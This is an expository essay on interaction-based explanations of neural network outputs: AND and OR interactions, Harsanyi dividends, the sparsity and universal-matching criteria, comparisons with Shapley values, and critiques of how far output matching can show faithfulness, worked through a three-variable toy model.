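# Sparsity and universal matching as criteria for faithful explanations of neural network outputs

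## What do sparsity and universal matching ask of an explanation?

Sparsity and universal matching are requirements for explanations that write a neural network's output on a single input as a sum of contributions. If the network scores a sentence for sentiment, for example, the contributions come from words and groups of words. Universal matching means that the sum equals the network's score for the full sentence and for every version with some words missing. Sparsity means that only a few contributions are large enough to matter. Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University developed both requirements in papers from 2023 onwards, for two kinds of contribution it calls AND interactions and OR interactions.

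### Masking an input

An explanation of this kind starts from a list of n input variables, which are units of the input that a researcher can remove whole, such as a word or phrase in a text or a patch in an image. Researchers choose these units themselves, which takes some judgement. In *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) selected ten words or phrases by hand from each prompt to a language model. For three-dimensional motorbike shapes, they used nine parts, including the seat, the light and the front wheel.

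The explanation accounts for a single number, the model output v. Most networks produce many numbers, so the researcher has to pick one, usually the log odds, log(p/(1 − p)). Here p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class or, in a language model, to the next token (a word or piece of a word). Log odds are 0 when p is 0.5 and about 2.2 when p is 0.9. They have no upper or lower limit, which suits an explanation whose terms are added together.

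A trained network needs a complete input, so a patch removed from an image must still be filled with some colour. Researchers therefore represent a variable's absence by replacing it with a baseline value, which they call masking. In a language model, Zhang and colleagues replace the embedding of each token in the phrase (the vector that represents the token inside the model) with one fixed embedding. In an image network, they overwrite the patch's features in an early layer, and for a motorbike, they move the part's points to the centre of the object. Zero and the variable's average over the dataset are common baseline values. In the 2023 conference paper *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (deep neural networks), Ren, Li and colleagues start from the average, adjust it within a small range, and say that the best choice remains an open problem. The choice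 matters a good deal because "the output without this word" always means the output with a particular substitute for the word.

A masked state is the input with some subset of its variables replaced by baseline values. Each variable is either masked or unmasked, so n variables give 2^n masked states, including the untouched input and the fully masked one. A six-word sentence has 64 masked states, while an input with 25 variables has more than 33 million. Zhang and colleagues faced too many masked states when they cut images into a grid of 25 blocks, so for one experiment they merged neighbouring blocks until 13 variables remained.

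A toy model with three variables keeps the numbers small enough to check by hand. Its output is v = x1 + 2·x2·x3, where each x is 1 if the variable is unmasked and 0 if it is masked. The model has eight masked states:

| x1 | x2 | x3 | Model output v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

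Someone who saw only the bottom row would know that the output on the full input is 3, but nothing about which variables that output depends on.

### AND and OR interactions

An interaction is a set of input variables together with a number called its effect. The explanation adds the effect to its predicted output whenever the masked state triggers the set. An interaction's order is the number of variables in its set.

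An AND interaction is triggered only when all the variables in its set are unmasked. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, illustrate this with the sentence "sit down and take it easy". The words "take", "it" and "easy" together mean "calm down", and a sentiment model may add something to its score for the phrase. Masking any one of the three words removes that whole effect. The effect includes only what the combination adds to its parts. If "easy" alone raises the score, that increase belongs to a separate interaction of order 1.

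The same idea applies to images. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that recognises a dog's face from three image regions in combination, so covering any one region removes their joint contribution. A combination's effect can also be negative. In a network that classified motorbikes, the light and front wheel together usually raised the score, while the front wheel combined with the middle and back of the frame usually lowered it.

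An OR interaction takes effect when at least one of its variables is present. Li and Zhang use the sentence "I think this movie is boring and disappointing". Either adjective is enough to turn the sentiment negative, so the effect disappears only when both are masked. When "boring" is present, "disappointing" contributes nothing more through this interaction. If each word lowered the score by its own amount and the two amounts added up, two interactions of order 1 would be enough, without an OR interaction.

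In a model with three variables, an AND interaction between x2 and x3 is active in the two of eight masked states where both are unmasked, and an OR interaction between them is active in the six where at least one is unmasked. For a single variable, AND and OR interactions are the same because the two conditions are identical.

### The two requirements

Write N for the full set of input variables, T for the variables left unmasked in some masked state, and v(T) for the model output on that state. With everything masked the output is v(∅), which serves as the starting constant. Universal matching is the requirement that, for every subset T of N,

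v(T) = v(∅) + (the effects of all AND interactions whose variables all lie in T) + (the effects of all OR interactions with at least one variable in T).

*Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (2025) gives the property in this form. It is demanding because it must hold for every subset, so one fixed list of effects has to satisfy 2^n equations. For the toy model, an explanation that got seven rows of the table right and the eighth wrong would fail.

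In practice, the equality is often relaxed slightly. Zhang and colleagues require the explanation's prediction to lie within a tolerance ε of the model output, and they set ε at 2 percent of the average gap between the outputs on the full input and the fully masked input. The limit applies to each masked state separately, so small errors on other states cannot offset a large error on one.

Universal matching covers every masked state of one input, but no other inputs. Each sentence gets its own list of interactions, and Ren and colleagues said in 2023 that different inputs mostly trigger different interactions. The requirement also covers only the parts of the input that the researcher chose to treat as variables. In the image experiments of Zhang and colleagues, ten of the 25 blocks were variables and the other fifteen were always visible, so the explanation does not describe what the network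 would do without those fifteen.

Sparsity requires all but a few interactions to have effects close to zero. With n variables, there can be up to 2^n AND interactions and 2^n OR interactions, or 2,048 in total for ten variables. Li and Zhang ask for a short list because people could not make sense of one that long. An interaction is salient when the absolute value of its effect exceeds a chosen threshold, and an explanation is sparse when it has few salient interactions compared with 2^n.

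The threshold for counting an interaction as salient differs between papers. Ren and colleagues in 2024 set it at 5 percent of the largest interaction effect found on the input, whereas the 2026 paper uses its tolerance ε, which scales with the range of the output. Counts of salient interactions under the two rules are therefore not directly comparable.

The two papers from 2023 call an explanation faithful when it matches the model on all masked states, and concise when few of its effects are salient. Either property is easy to achieve alone. A list of all 2^n outputs matches the model perfectly, and an explanation with only one term is sparse. Achieving both at once is hard, and Li and Zhang acknowledge a trade-off between them.

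### Where the requirements came from

The mathematics comes from cooperative game theory, which studies players who form coalitions and assigns each coalition a worth, the amount its members can obtain together. The Shanghai papers take their measure of an AND interaction from Harsanyi (1963), *A simplified bargaining model for the n-person cooperative game*. This measure, now known as the Harsanyi dividend, is the worth of a coalition minus the dividends of all the smaller coalitions inside it. *Weighted Proportional Toll Sharing on General Highway Networks* (2026) applies the dividend to road tolls and credits it to an earlier Harsanyi paper of 1959. In one of its examples, three road segments earn 90 together but have a dividend of zero, because two of the pairs among them already account for 60 and 30.

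Ren and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks in the 2023 conference paper. They replaced players with input variables, and a coalition's worth with the model's output on a masked state. The paper arranges the interactions in what it calls a causal graph. The bottom layer records which variables are masked, the middle layer holds the AND interactions, and the top node adds up the effects of the interactions that the masked state triggers. "Causal" here refers to the mathematical relation between the network's input and output. Ren and colleagues state that they do not mean causes in the world that the data describe. The paper also uses the terms "faithfulness" and "conciseness".

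In a technical note summarising methods from a study of a network that plays the board game Go, Li and Zhang then added OR interactions and stated the matching requirement for AND and OR interactions together. In 2024 Ren and colleagues returned to AND interactions alone and listed three properties that interactions should have to count as faithful patterns of inference. These were sparsity and universal matching, both under their current names, and transferability, which means that salient interactions should recur across different inputs of the same category. Transferability can't be checked on a single explanation, so it is perhaps better thought of as a test of the whole approach.

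Zhang and colleagues restated the criteria in August 2026, keeping the substance but changing the labels. They use "faithfulness" to cover both "fidelity" (universal matching) and "conciseness" (sparsity), whereas in 2023 "faithful" meant matching alone. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, another paper from August 2026, proves universal matching for AND and OR interactions together, as a property of a "surrogate logical model", a simple stand-in whose outputs agree with the network's.

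### Output match, faithfulness and plausibility

Elsewhere in interpretability research, faithfulness has a broader meaning than agreement between outputs. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define it as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. They use "fidelity" for how well an explanation that can itself make predictions mimics the model's decisions. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, calls this comparison "output faithfulness". Output match is a plainer name for it, and universal matching is an unusually thorough kind of output match.

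If an explanation predicts outputs that the model does not give, something in the explanation is wrong. Matching outputs establish that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning only if we also assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg state this assumption without endorsing it, and it can fail in the toy model. A program that stored the eight rows of the table and looked up the answer would agree with x1 + 2·x2·x3 on every masked state without multiplying anything.

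Real cases are similar but less tidy. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) warns that an explanation model can perform almost identically to a black box while using completely different features. Its example is ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation approximated the score with a linear model, and the paper objects that this gave it no grounds to conclude that the features important in the linear model were also important in COMPAS. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which studies the use of open language models to explain closed ones, tests agreement at three levels: predictions, the inputs that drive them, and internal mechanisms, since two models can make the same predictions from different inputs.

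Universal matching is harder to satisfy by accident than agreement on ordinary inputs, because the explanation must match the network's output even when particular variables are masked. But it still only compares the explanation's outputs with the network's outputs. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation is "not fully equivalent to the true function" that the network computes.

Plausibility is the degree to which an explanation convinces a human reader, and an explanation can be plausible without being faithful at all. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation that does not reflect how the model made the prediction. They call this possibly the worst case, and they argue that human opinions of an explanation should not be used to test whether it is faithful. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing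 Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, also separates plausibility from faithfulness and adds utility, which is whether the explanation helps its user do something.

"Take it easy" is a plausible interaction because English speakers already know the phrase, but that isn't evidence that a given network treats the three words as a unit. A network might just as well have a strong interaction between words that no reader would group together. Zhang and colleagues say that the phrases a network learns may differ from human intuition. Sparsity was originally a way to keep the list of interactions short enough for readers to understand. Its reclassification in 2026 as a criterion for faithfulness rests on the stronger claim that a few interactions that reproduce all the outputs are basic patterns in the network's own inference, but a short list cannot establish this by itself.

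## Why should an explanation reproduce the model's output exactly?

Many methods explain a neural network by fitting a simpler model to its output, and researchers judge the simpler model by how closely it fits. In an appendix to their 2023 paper, Ren and colleagues object that a good fit does not show whether the explanation still holds when the input changes. Universal matching addresses this for one kind of change, masking, by requiring the explanation to reproduce the model's output on masked inputs with little or no error. Looser standards are easier to meet, so the case for this one depends on which mistakes they allow.

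### What a remainder can hide

Suppose a bank's network outputs the log odds that an applicant will repay a loan, and the bank approves the loan if the output is above 0. For one applicant the output is −0.2, so the loan is refused. An explanation lists two contributions, +6 for a high income and −5.5 for heavy debts, which add up to +0.5. The missing −0.7 is small compared with either contribution, but without it the explanation implies that the loan should have been approved.

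The problem remains even when researchers report how much of the output an explanation covers. Ren and colleagues measure coverage by adding up the absolute effects of the listed interactions and dividing by that total plus the absolute size of the remainder. The loan explanation would score 11.5/12.2, or 94 percent. Two real examples in their paper score 95.8 percent (a sentence that one network classified as positive) and 99.1 percent (a sentence that another network accepted as grammatical). Those outputs were far from zero, at 15.97 and 5.94, so the remainders probably did not change the decisions. With an output close to zero, the remainder could change the decision even at the same percentages.

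The ratio also uses only the full input, where omitted effects can cancel. An explanation that leaves out one interaction worth +4 and another worth −4 has no remainder and scores 100 percent. Masking a variable that belongs to only one of them removes that interaction and leaves an error of 4.

An explanation that omits even one interaction can miss an important reason for the model's output. Ren and colleagues studied a network trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical, and found that the words "John placed" had a joint effect of −3.92 on its output for a correct sentence. This effect probably contributed to the network's mistaken rejection of the sentence.

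Limiting the error at every masked state restricts what an explanation can omit. When all other variables are masked, the AND effect of a pair is the output with both variables visible, minus the output with each one alone, plus the output with neither. If an explanation's predictions are within ε of the network's outputs on those four states, the pair effect they imply can be wrong by at most 4ε. With the tolerance that Zhang and colleagues chose, this is 8 percent of the average gap between the unmasked and fully masked outputs. The bound is much looser for larger sets. The effect of five variables depends on 32 outputs, so the error can be as large as 64 percent of the gap.

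### One output, many explanations

The best-known attribution is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a way to share a coalition's earnings among its members. In a network, a variable's Shapley value is the change in output from unmasking that variable, averaged over all the orders in which the variables could be unmasked. The values always add up to the difference between the network's output on the full input and its output on the fully masked input. Game theorists call this property efficiency, and it applies only to the full input.

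In the toy model v = x1 + 2·x2·x3, unmasking x1 always adds 1. Unmasking x2 adds 2 if x3 is already visible and nothing otherwise. x3 comes before x2 in half of all orders, so the Shapley value of x2 is 1, and by symmetry so is that of x3. Li and Zhang restate a theorem from Harsanyi that gives the same values more directly. It says that the Shapley value divides the effect of each AND interaction equally among its variables. The toy model has an interaction of 1 for x1 alone and 2 for x2 and x3 together, so each variable has a Shapley value of 1.

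The three values sum to 3, which is the correct output for the full input. They do much worse as an additive model, in which the predicted output is the sum of the values of whichever variables are visible:

| x1 | x2 | x3 | Model output v | Sum of Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
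| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Four of the eight predictions are too high by 1, the ones where exactly one of x2 and x3 is visible. x2 contributes nothing without x3, but a reader of the scores would naturally think it contributes something by itself.

The last column is also the exact output of another model, x1 + x2 + x3. That model has the same Shapley values and the same full output as the toy model, so someone who knows only those numbers cannot tell whether x2 and x3 work separately or only together. Better scores would not help, because masking x2 in the toy model lowers the output by 2 when x3 is visible and by 0 when x3 is masked, and no single score for x2 can equal both.

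A score of zero can mislead too. In the model x2 − 2·x2·x3, the Shapley value of x2 is 0, because its own effect contributes 1 and its half of the joint effect contributes −1. Yet masking x2 in the full input changes the output from −1 to 0.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the problem is general. Their theorem covers attributions that are complete (the scores add up to the output minus a baseline) and linear (if a model is a sum of functions, one for each variable, then each variable's score depends only on its own function). Two of the most popular methods meet both conditions: SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, and Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each variable along a path from a baseline to the input. The theorem shows that, for models as flexible as neural networks, uncountably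 many pairs of models have identical scores but arbitrarily different behaviour near the input.

A loan applicant may want to know whether a higher credit score would help. Someone who relies on feature attributions such as Shapley values cannot, in general, answer such questions better than by random guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues give an example from clinical trials, where researchers saw Shapley values near zero and concluded that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the hazard ratio for survival, an inference that the values alone do not support.

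The theorem concerns small changes to a variable that can take many values, whereas masking switches a variable between two, so the theorem does not strictly apply to masked states, although the toy models illustrate a similar point there. Because masking uses only two values, an explanation that satisfies universal matching may be exact at the loan applicant's actual credit score and at the baseline value but leave every score in between unexplained.

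### Predictions that can fail

An explanation that claims universal matching predicts the model's output for every masked state, and anyone who can run the model can check those predictions. For the review that calls a film "boring and disappointing", one explanation might give each adjective a separate effect of −2, which implies that masking "boring" raises the score by 2. Another might give the two adjectives an OR interaction of −2, which implies that the score doesn't change until both are masked. Running the model once with "boring" masked would refute at least one of them. Without that test, people would have to choose between the explanations by how reasonable they sound.

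Bilodeau and colleagues argue that once a user has stated a concrete question, evaluating the model repeatedly on altered inputs can answer it better than many elaborate attribution methods. This supports testing explanations on masked states, but a researcher who can get any masked output by running the model may wonder why an explanation should predict it. The best reason is that an explanation can compress the outputs. Few people could learn much from a table of 1,024 outputs, but a dozen interactions that imply all 1,024 might be quite informative.

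Compression also determines how much evidence a match provides. A full set of AND interactions contains 2^n effects calculated from the 2^n outputs, so it can match any outputs, including random ones. A list much shorter than the number of masked states could fail to match, so a match is evidence about the network. Universal matching therefore needs sparsity to be informative, not only to make explanations easier to read.

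### How far attributions miss

Ren and colleagues measured the errors of several existing methods with a quantity they call unfaithfulness, which is the squared difference between the network's output and the explanation's prediction, averaged over all masked states. For Shapley values on the toy model, errors of 1 in four of the eight states give an unfaithfulness of 0.5.

The experiments used networks trained on three tabular datasets, one each for detecting commercials on TV news channels, predicting income from census records and predicting demand for shared bikes. The figures below are for five-layer networks. The scores are in squared units of each network's output, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

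| Explanation | TV news | Census | Bike sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 125.5 | 55.6 | 11,000 |
| Input × Gradient | 738.7 | 408.1 | 140,000 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 317.6 | 155.1 | 140,000 |
| Occlusion | 1,386.2 | 638.7 | 62,000 |
| Shapley interaction index | 6,231.2 | 2,726.1 | 120,000 |
| Shapley-Taylor index, sets of up to 2 | 182.0 | 34.7 | 7,685 |
| Shapley-Taylor index, sets of up to 3 | 177.7 | 41.0 | 10,000 |
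| All Harsanyi dividends | 9.4 × 10^-12 | 8.5 × 10^-12 | 2.6 × 10^-9 |

On TV news, the first row's unfaithfulness of 125.5 corresponds to a root-mean-square error of about 11 in the output's own units, while the dividends in the last row have almost no error. The dividends had to match because the network has ten input variables, and Ren and colleagues calculated 1,024 dividends from its 1,024 outputs and then used them to recover the same outputs. The remaining error is about what one would expect from computer rounding. The last row confirms that the theorem holds and that the code works, but it would look much the same for any network.

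The comparison also puts the other methods at a disadvantage, because nobody designed attributions to predict masked outputs. Ren and colleagues treat each variable's score as the effect of an interaction of order 1, which it was never meant to represent. The Shapley value is meant to divide a total fairly among the variables, and a fair division doesn't have to predict the output when some of them are masked.

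Some of the largest errors seem to come from counting the same effect more than once. Occlusion masks one variable at a time and records how far the output falls. In the toy model, masking either x2 or x3 removes their whole joint effect, so the scores are 1, 2 and 2, which add up to 5 instead of 3. The Shapley interaction index scores sets of variables as well as single ones. In the toy model, it gives the pair a score of 2 and each of the three variables a score of 1, so the total is again 5.

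The Shapley-Taylor index avoids this double counting. With sets of up to two variables, it would reproduce the toy model exactly. Real networks also have interactions among larger sets, and the index has to assign their effects to the largest sets it allows. The total then matches the network's output for the full input but not for every masked state. Adding terms for pairs of variables doesn't guarantee an improvement. On the census network, the index with pairs did better than the Shapley values (34.7 against 55.6), but on TV news it did worse (182.0 against 125.5).

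The table suggests that attributions are unreliable for predicting what happens when someone removes part of the input. It does not show that Shapley values are wrong as shares of the full output. Ren and colleagues also did not think that a low error was enough to make an explanation trustworthy. They chose not to fit the effects freely to minimise unfaithfulness, because effects chosen in this way "usually lack sufficient support for their physical meanings", and instead used Harsanyi dividends, which already had an established meaning in game theory.

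### Would an exact explanation replace the model?

Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". She reasons that an explanation completely faithful to what the model computes would equal the model, so nobody would need the original. Any other explanation must misrepresent the model somewhere. If an explanation agrees with the model 90 percent of the time, it is wrong the other 10 percent, and users who cannot tell when it is wrong have reason to distrust it in every case.

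The second half of this argument is a good case for exactness, but the first half implies that exactness is pointless, because any exact explanation would make the original model redundant.

Rudin overlooks the possibility that an explanation can be exact for one input without coming close to replacing the model. The universal matching theorem in *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) covers only a given input and the masked states made from it. For a prompt divided into ten phrases, that means 1,024 of the countless inputs that a language model accepts. Researchers also have to run the model on masked states to obtain the list of interactions.

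I think this answers the logical objection, but it leaves much of her practical concern in place.

Rudin warns that an explanation may be inaccurate in parts of the input space, and universal matching guarantees a match only on the masked states. A judge who had an exact list of interactions for one defendant could not apply it to the next. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, which would give about 10^39 masked states, so anyone who wanted an exact explanation would have to combine most of the factors or hold them fixed. Rudin proposes using an interpretable model from the start. She reports that three simple rules, based mainly on age and past crimes, predict reoffending as accurately as COMPAS does. Where such a model exists, an exact explanation of the complicated one adds little.

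### Equal outputs from different computations

The other main objection is that two models can give the same outputs for different reasons, as the toy model and a stored table of its outputs do. Ren and colleagues accept this in their 2024 paper, where they write of earlier surrogate models that a good match between outputs cannot fully guarantee that the surrogate and the network use the same inference patterns. The same reasoning applies to a surrogate built from interactions.

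Requiring an exact match rules out some false explanations that fit ordinary data well. Rudin describes how an explanation of a reoffending score might use race when the original model does not, because race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data. Suppose race is among the model's inputs but the model ignores it. Masking race would then leave the output unchanged, so an explanation that gave race an effect of its own would not match the output. The mismatch would appear despite the correlations, because masking can change race without changing age or criminal history.

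Matching a model's outputs on every masked state does not show how the model computes them. For example, the formula x1 + x2 + x3 − |x2 − x3|, where the vertical bars mean the absolute difference, involves no multiplication. It still gives the same outputs as the toy model, x1 + 2·x2·x3, on all eight masked states, and therefore has the same AND interactions. The two formulas differ only at values that masking never produces. If x1 is 0 and both x2 and x3 are 0.5, the toy model gives 0.5 and the other formula gives 1.

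Even for a single model, more than one explanation may reproduce the outputs exactly. There is only one exact solution if all interactions are AND interactions, but allowing OR interactions makes others possible. One explanation of the toy model has an effect of 1 for x1 and an AND interaction of 2 between x2 and x3. Another has separate effects of 1, 2 and 2 for x1, x2 and x3, and an OR interaction of −2 between x2 and x3. Both match the model's outputs in all eight states. Sparsity favours the first because it has two effects instead of four, but a preference for fewer effects is not evidence about what happens inside the model. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that AND and OR interactions are not the only possible representation of a network's inference patterns.

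Ren and colleagues claimed in their 2023 paper that matching on all masked states guarantees that their causal graph encodes "the same logic" as the network. They explained "logic" as the set of interactions, and on that definition the claim is true but only restates the match. If "logic" means the steps by which the network reaches its output, the claim does not follow from the match.

The 2024 paper is more careful, stating that an AND interaction with a non-zero effect describes the function of the whole network, which need not contain any neuron that represents the interaction. It also bases its case for faithfulness on the combination of sparsity, universal matching, transferability and discrimination. Discrimination means that an interaction found in different inputs consistently favours the same category. A set of interactions could match every masked state and still lack transferability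 or discrimination, so these two properties provide evidence that matching cannot. But researchers calculate them from the same kind of masked outputs, without looking at the network's internal steps.

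## How can a sum of interactions match every masked input?

To build an exact explanation, a researcher runs the model on every masked state and combines the outputs using the Harsanyi dividend, which gives the effect of each AND interaction. The effects then add up to the model's output in every masked state. This holds for any function of the masked states, including a neural network.

### What a set adds beyond its parts

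The dividend of a set of variables is the output when only those variables are visible, minus the dividends of all the smaller sets inside it. The smallest of these is the empty set, whose dividend is v(∅). For a single variable and for a pair, this gives

I({2}) = v({2}) − v(∅)

I({2,3}) = v({2,3}) − v({2}) − v({3}) + v(∅)

The pair's formula adds v(∅) back because v({2,3}) includes it only once, but subtracting v({2}) and v({3}) removes it twice.

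For a set S of any size, the formula is

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |L|) v(L), summed over every subset L of S,

where |S| and |L| are the numbers of variables in S and L. An output v(L) has a plus sign if L leaves out an even number of the variables in S, and a minus sign if it leaves out an odd number.

The technical note by Li and Zhang misprints this formula, with v(S) in place of v(L). As printed, the formula would make every interaction's effect zero, because half the subsets of any non-empty set have a plus sign and half have a minus sign. The formula is correct in the 2023 conference paper by Ren and colleagues.

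The dividends of larger sets are easier to interpret one variable at a time. Li and Zhang list a recursive property in which the effect of a set with one variable added equals the original set's effect when that variable is visible minus its effect when that variable is masked. In the toy model v = x1 + 2·x2·x3, unmasking x2 adds 2 when x3 is visible and 0 when x3 is masked, so the pair has an effect of 2. Similarly, the effect of "take", "it" and "easy" is how much unmasking "it" changes the joint effect of "take" and "easy".

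### Why the sum always matches

The matching theorem for AND interactions states that, for every set T of visible variables,

v(T) = Σ I(S), summed over every subset S of T.

The empty set is one of these subsets, so the sum already includes the starting constant v(∅). *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024), which applies interactions to language models that judge legal cases, gives a full proof. It uses inclusion and exclusion, a way of counting in which repeated terms cancel:

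1. Replace each I(S) in the sum with its formula. The sum becomes a long list of outputs v(L), some with a plus sign and some with a minus sign.
2. Gather all the copies of one output v(L). There is one copy for each set S that contains L and lies inside T.
3. The output v(T) has only one copy, which comes from I(T) and has a plus sign.
4. For any smaller L, pick a variable that is in T but not in L. Pair each set S that lacks this variable with the same set plus the variable. The two sets differ in size by one, so their copies of v(L) have opposite signs and cancel.

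When the interactions for all subsets of T are added, every term cancels except v(T). If T is {2,3}, for example, v(∅) has a plus sign in I(∅), a minus sign in each of I({2}) and I({3}), and a plus sign in I({2,3}), so its copies add up to zero. The published proof counts the copies instead of pairing them. If T has k more variables than a smaller subset L, the signs on the copies of v(L) add up to (1 − 1)^k, which is also zero.

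### Only one list of AND effects fits

The theorem shows that the dividends work. They are also the only list of AND effects that works, though the theorem doesn't show this. Each masked state gives one equation and each set has one unknown effect, so there are 2^n equations and 2^n unknowns.

The equations can be solved in order of the number of visible variables. The fully masked state involves only the empty set, so I(∅) must equal v(∅). A state with one visible variable adds one unknown, the effect of that variable, and the equation determines it. With two visible variables, the only new unknown is the effect of the pair. Every later equation also has exactly one new unknown, so the solution is unique. Ren and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on how interactions change during training, credit this uniqueness result to both Grabisch and Roubens (1999) and the 2023 conference paper.

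In the toy model, I({1}) = 1 and I({2,3}) = 2, and the other six effects are zero. The calculation for all three variables together is

I({1,2,3}) = 3 − 1 − 1 − 2 + 1 + 0 + 0 − 0 = 0.

The two non-zero effects can be read from the formula x1 + 2·x2·x3. A product of variables that are each 0 or 1 equals 1 only when all of them are 1, so every product in such a formula is an AND interaction and its coefficient is the effect. Any function of n mask variables has exactly one formula of this kind, and its coefficients are the dividends.

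The solution is unique only after the researcher has chosen the variables, the baseline values and the output to explain.

### The same outputs from OR interactions

An OR interaction stops applying only when all its variables are masked, so swapping "visible" and "masked" turns it into an AND interaction. The OR formula follows from this swap.

J(S) is what masking the variables in S together adds to the output on the full input, beyond what masking smaller subsets of S adds. We compute it by replacing v(L) in the dividend formula with v(N \ L), the output when the variables in L are masked and all the others are visible.

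The matching theorem applies to these effects too, so the output in any state is the sum of J(S) over all the sets whose variables are all masked. In the fully masked state every set counts, and the total is v(∅). Making the variables in T visible removes J(S) for every set that has at least one variable in T. The output is then

v(T) = v(∅) − Σ J(S), summed over every set S with at least one variable in T.

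This is already an explanation made of OR interactions, in which each effect is −J(S). For any non-empty set, then,

I_or(S) = −Σ (−1)^(|S| − |L|) v(N \ L), summed over every subset L of S.

Li and Zhang give this formula and state that no other formula works when all the interactions are OR interactions. The uniqueness argument for AND interactions also applies here, with "visible" and "masked" swapped.

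For a single variable, the OR effect is the drop in output from masking that variable in the full input. In the toy model these drops are 1, 2 and 2, the same as the occlusion scores. They add up to 5, which is 2 too high. The OR effect of x2 and x3 together is −(3 − 1 − 1 + 1) = −2, which removes the excess. The other OR effects are zero.

Both explanations match the model in all eight states:

| Visible variables | AND effects that apply | OR effects that apply | Model output v |
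|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | none | 0 |
| x1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | none | 2 − 2 | 0 |
| x3 | none | 2 − 2 | 0 |
| x1, x2 | 1 | 1 + 2 − 2 | 1 |
| x1, x3 | 1 | 1 + 2 − 2 | 1 |
| x2, x3 | 2 | 2 + 2 − 2 | 2 |
| x1, x2, x3 | 1 + 2 | 1 + 2 + 2 − 2 | 3 |

The wrong kind of interaction can make a simple relation hard to recognise. In an explanation with only AND interactions, the OR effect of −2 for "boring" and "disappointing" becomes −2 for each word and +2 for the pair. A reader could take the +2 to mean that the combination adds positive sentiment, when it only corrects for counting the same −2 effect twice.

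The problem grows quickly with the number of variables. Rewriting one AND interaction among m variables takes 2^m − 1 OR interactions, which is seven for three variables and 1,023 for ten. Rewriting one OR interaction takes the same number of AND interactions.

### Combining AND and OR interactions

A model may contain both AND and OR relations. Suppose a model adds 1 to its output when x1, x2 and x3 are all visible, and another 1 when at least one of x4, x5 and x6 is visible. One AND interaction and one OR interaction describe it completely, whereas using only one kind would require eight interactions.

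To use both AND and OR interactions, researchers split each masked output into two parts, v(T) = v_and(T) + v_or(T), and apply the AND formula to the first and the OR formula to the second. The AND effects reproduce v_and(T) in every state and the OR effects reproduce v_or(T), so their sum satisfies the universal matching equation for v(T). *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* assigns all of v(∅) to the AND part, which makes v_or(∅) zero and avoids counting the constant twice.

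Several of the Shanghai papers write the two parts as ½v(T) + γ_T and ½v(T) − γ_T, where γ_T is an adjustable number with a separate value for each masked state. γ_T cancels when the parts are added, so the match is exact whatever its value.

This leaves room for some very strange explanations. Take the AND explanation of the toy model, in which the OR part is zero everywhere. In the state where only x2 is visible, the output is 0. Change the AND part there to 100 and the OR part to −100, and leave the other seven states alone. Recalculating the effects then adds the following amounts to the list:

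| Set | Added to the AND effect | Added to the OR effect |
|---|---|---|
| {2} | 100 | 0 |
| {1,2} | −100 | 0 |
| {2,3} | −100 | 0 |
| {1,3} | 0 | 100 |
| {1,2,3} | 100 | −100 |

These additions cancel in all eight states, so the explanation is still exact. But it now includes huge effects for a model whose output never exceeds 3.

The equations cannot rule this out because there are fewer equations than unknowns. With ten variables, there are 2,048 possible effects but only 1,024 masked outputs to match. Researchers therefore need another criterion for choosing a split, and they generally look for the one with the smallest sum of absolute effects.

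### From interactions to Shapley values

Harsanyi's theorem that Shapley values divide each AND effect equally can be written as

φ(i) = Σ I(S) / |S|, summed over every set S that contains variable i.

If we unmask the variables one at a time in random order, an AND effect appears when the last variable in its set becomes visible. Each variable in the set is equally likely to be last, so averaging over all orders gives each an equal share of the effect.

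The same reasoning applies to OR interactions, except that the effect appears as soon as one member is visible. In the OR explanation of the toy model, x2 receives its own effect of 2 and half of the −2 that it shares with x3, so its Shapley value is 1, as in the AND explanation. Shapley values depend only on the model's outputs, so every exact explanation gives the same ones, even after the additions of 100 and −100.

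*Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* uses equal sharing to assess legal models. Legal experts and volunteers marked the phrases in each case as relevant, irrelevant or forbidden. If half the phrases in an OR interaction are relevant, half of its effect counts as reliable.

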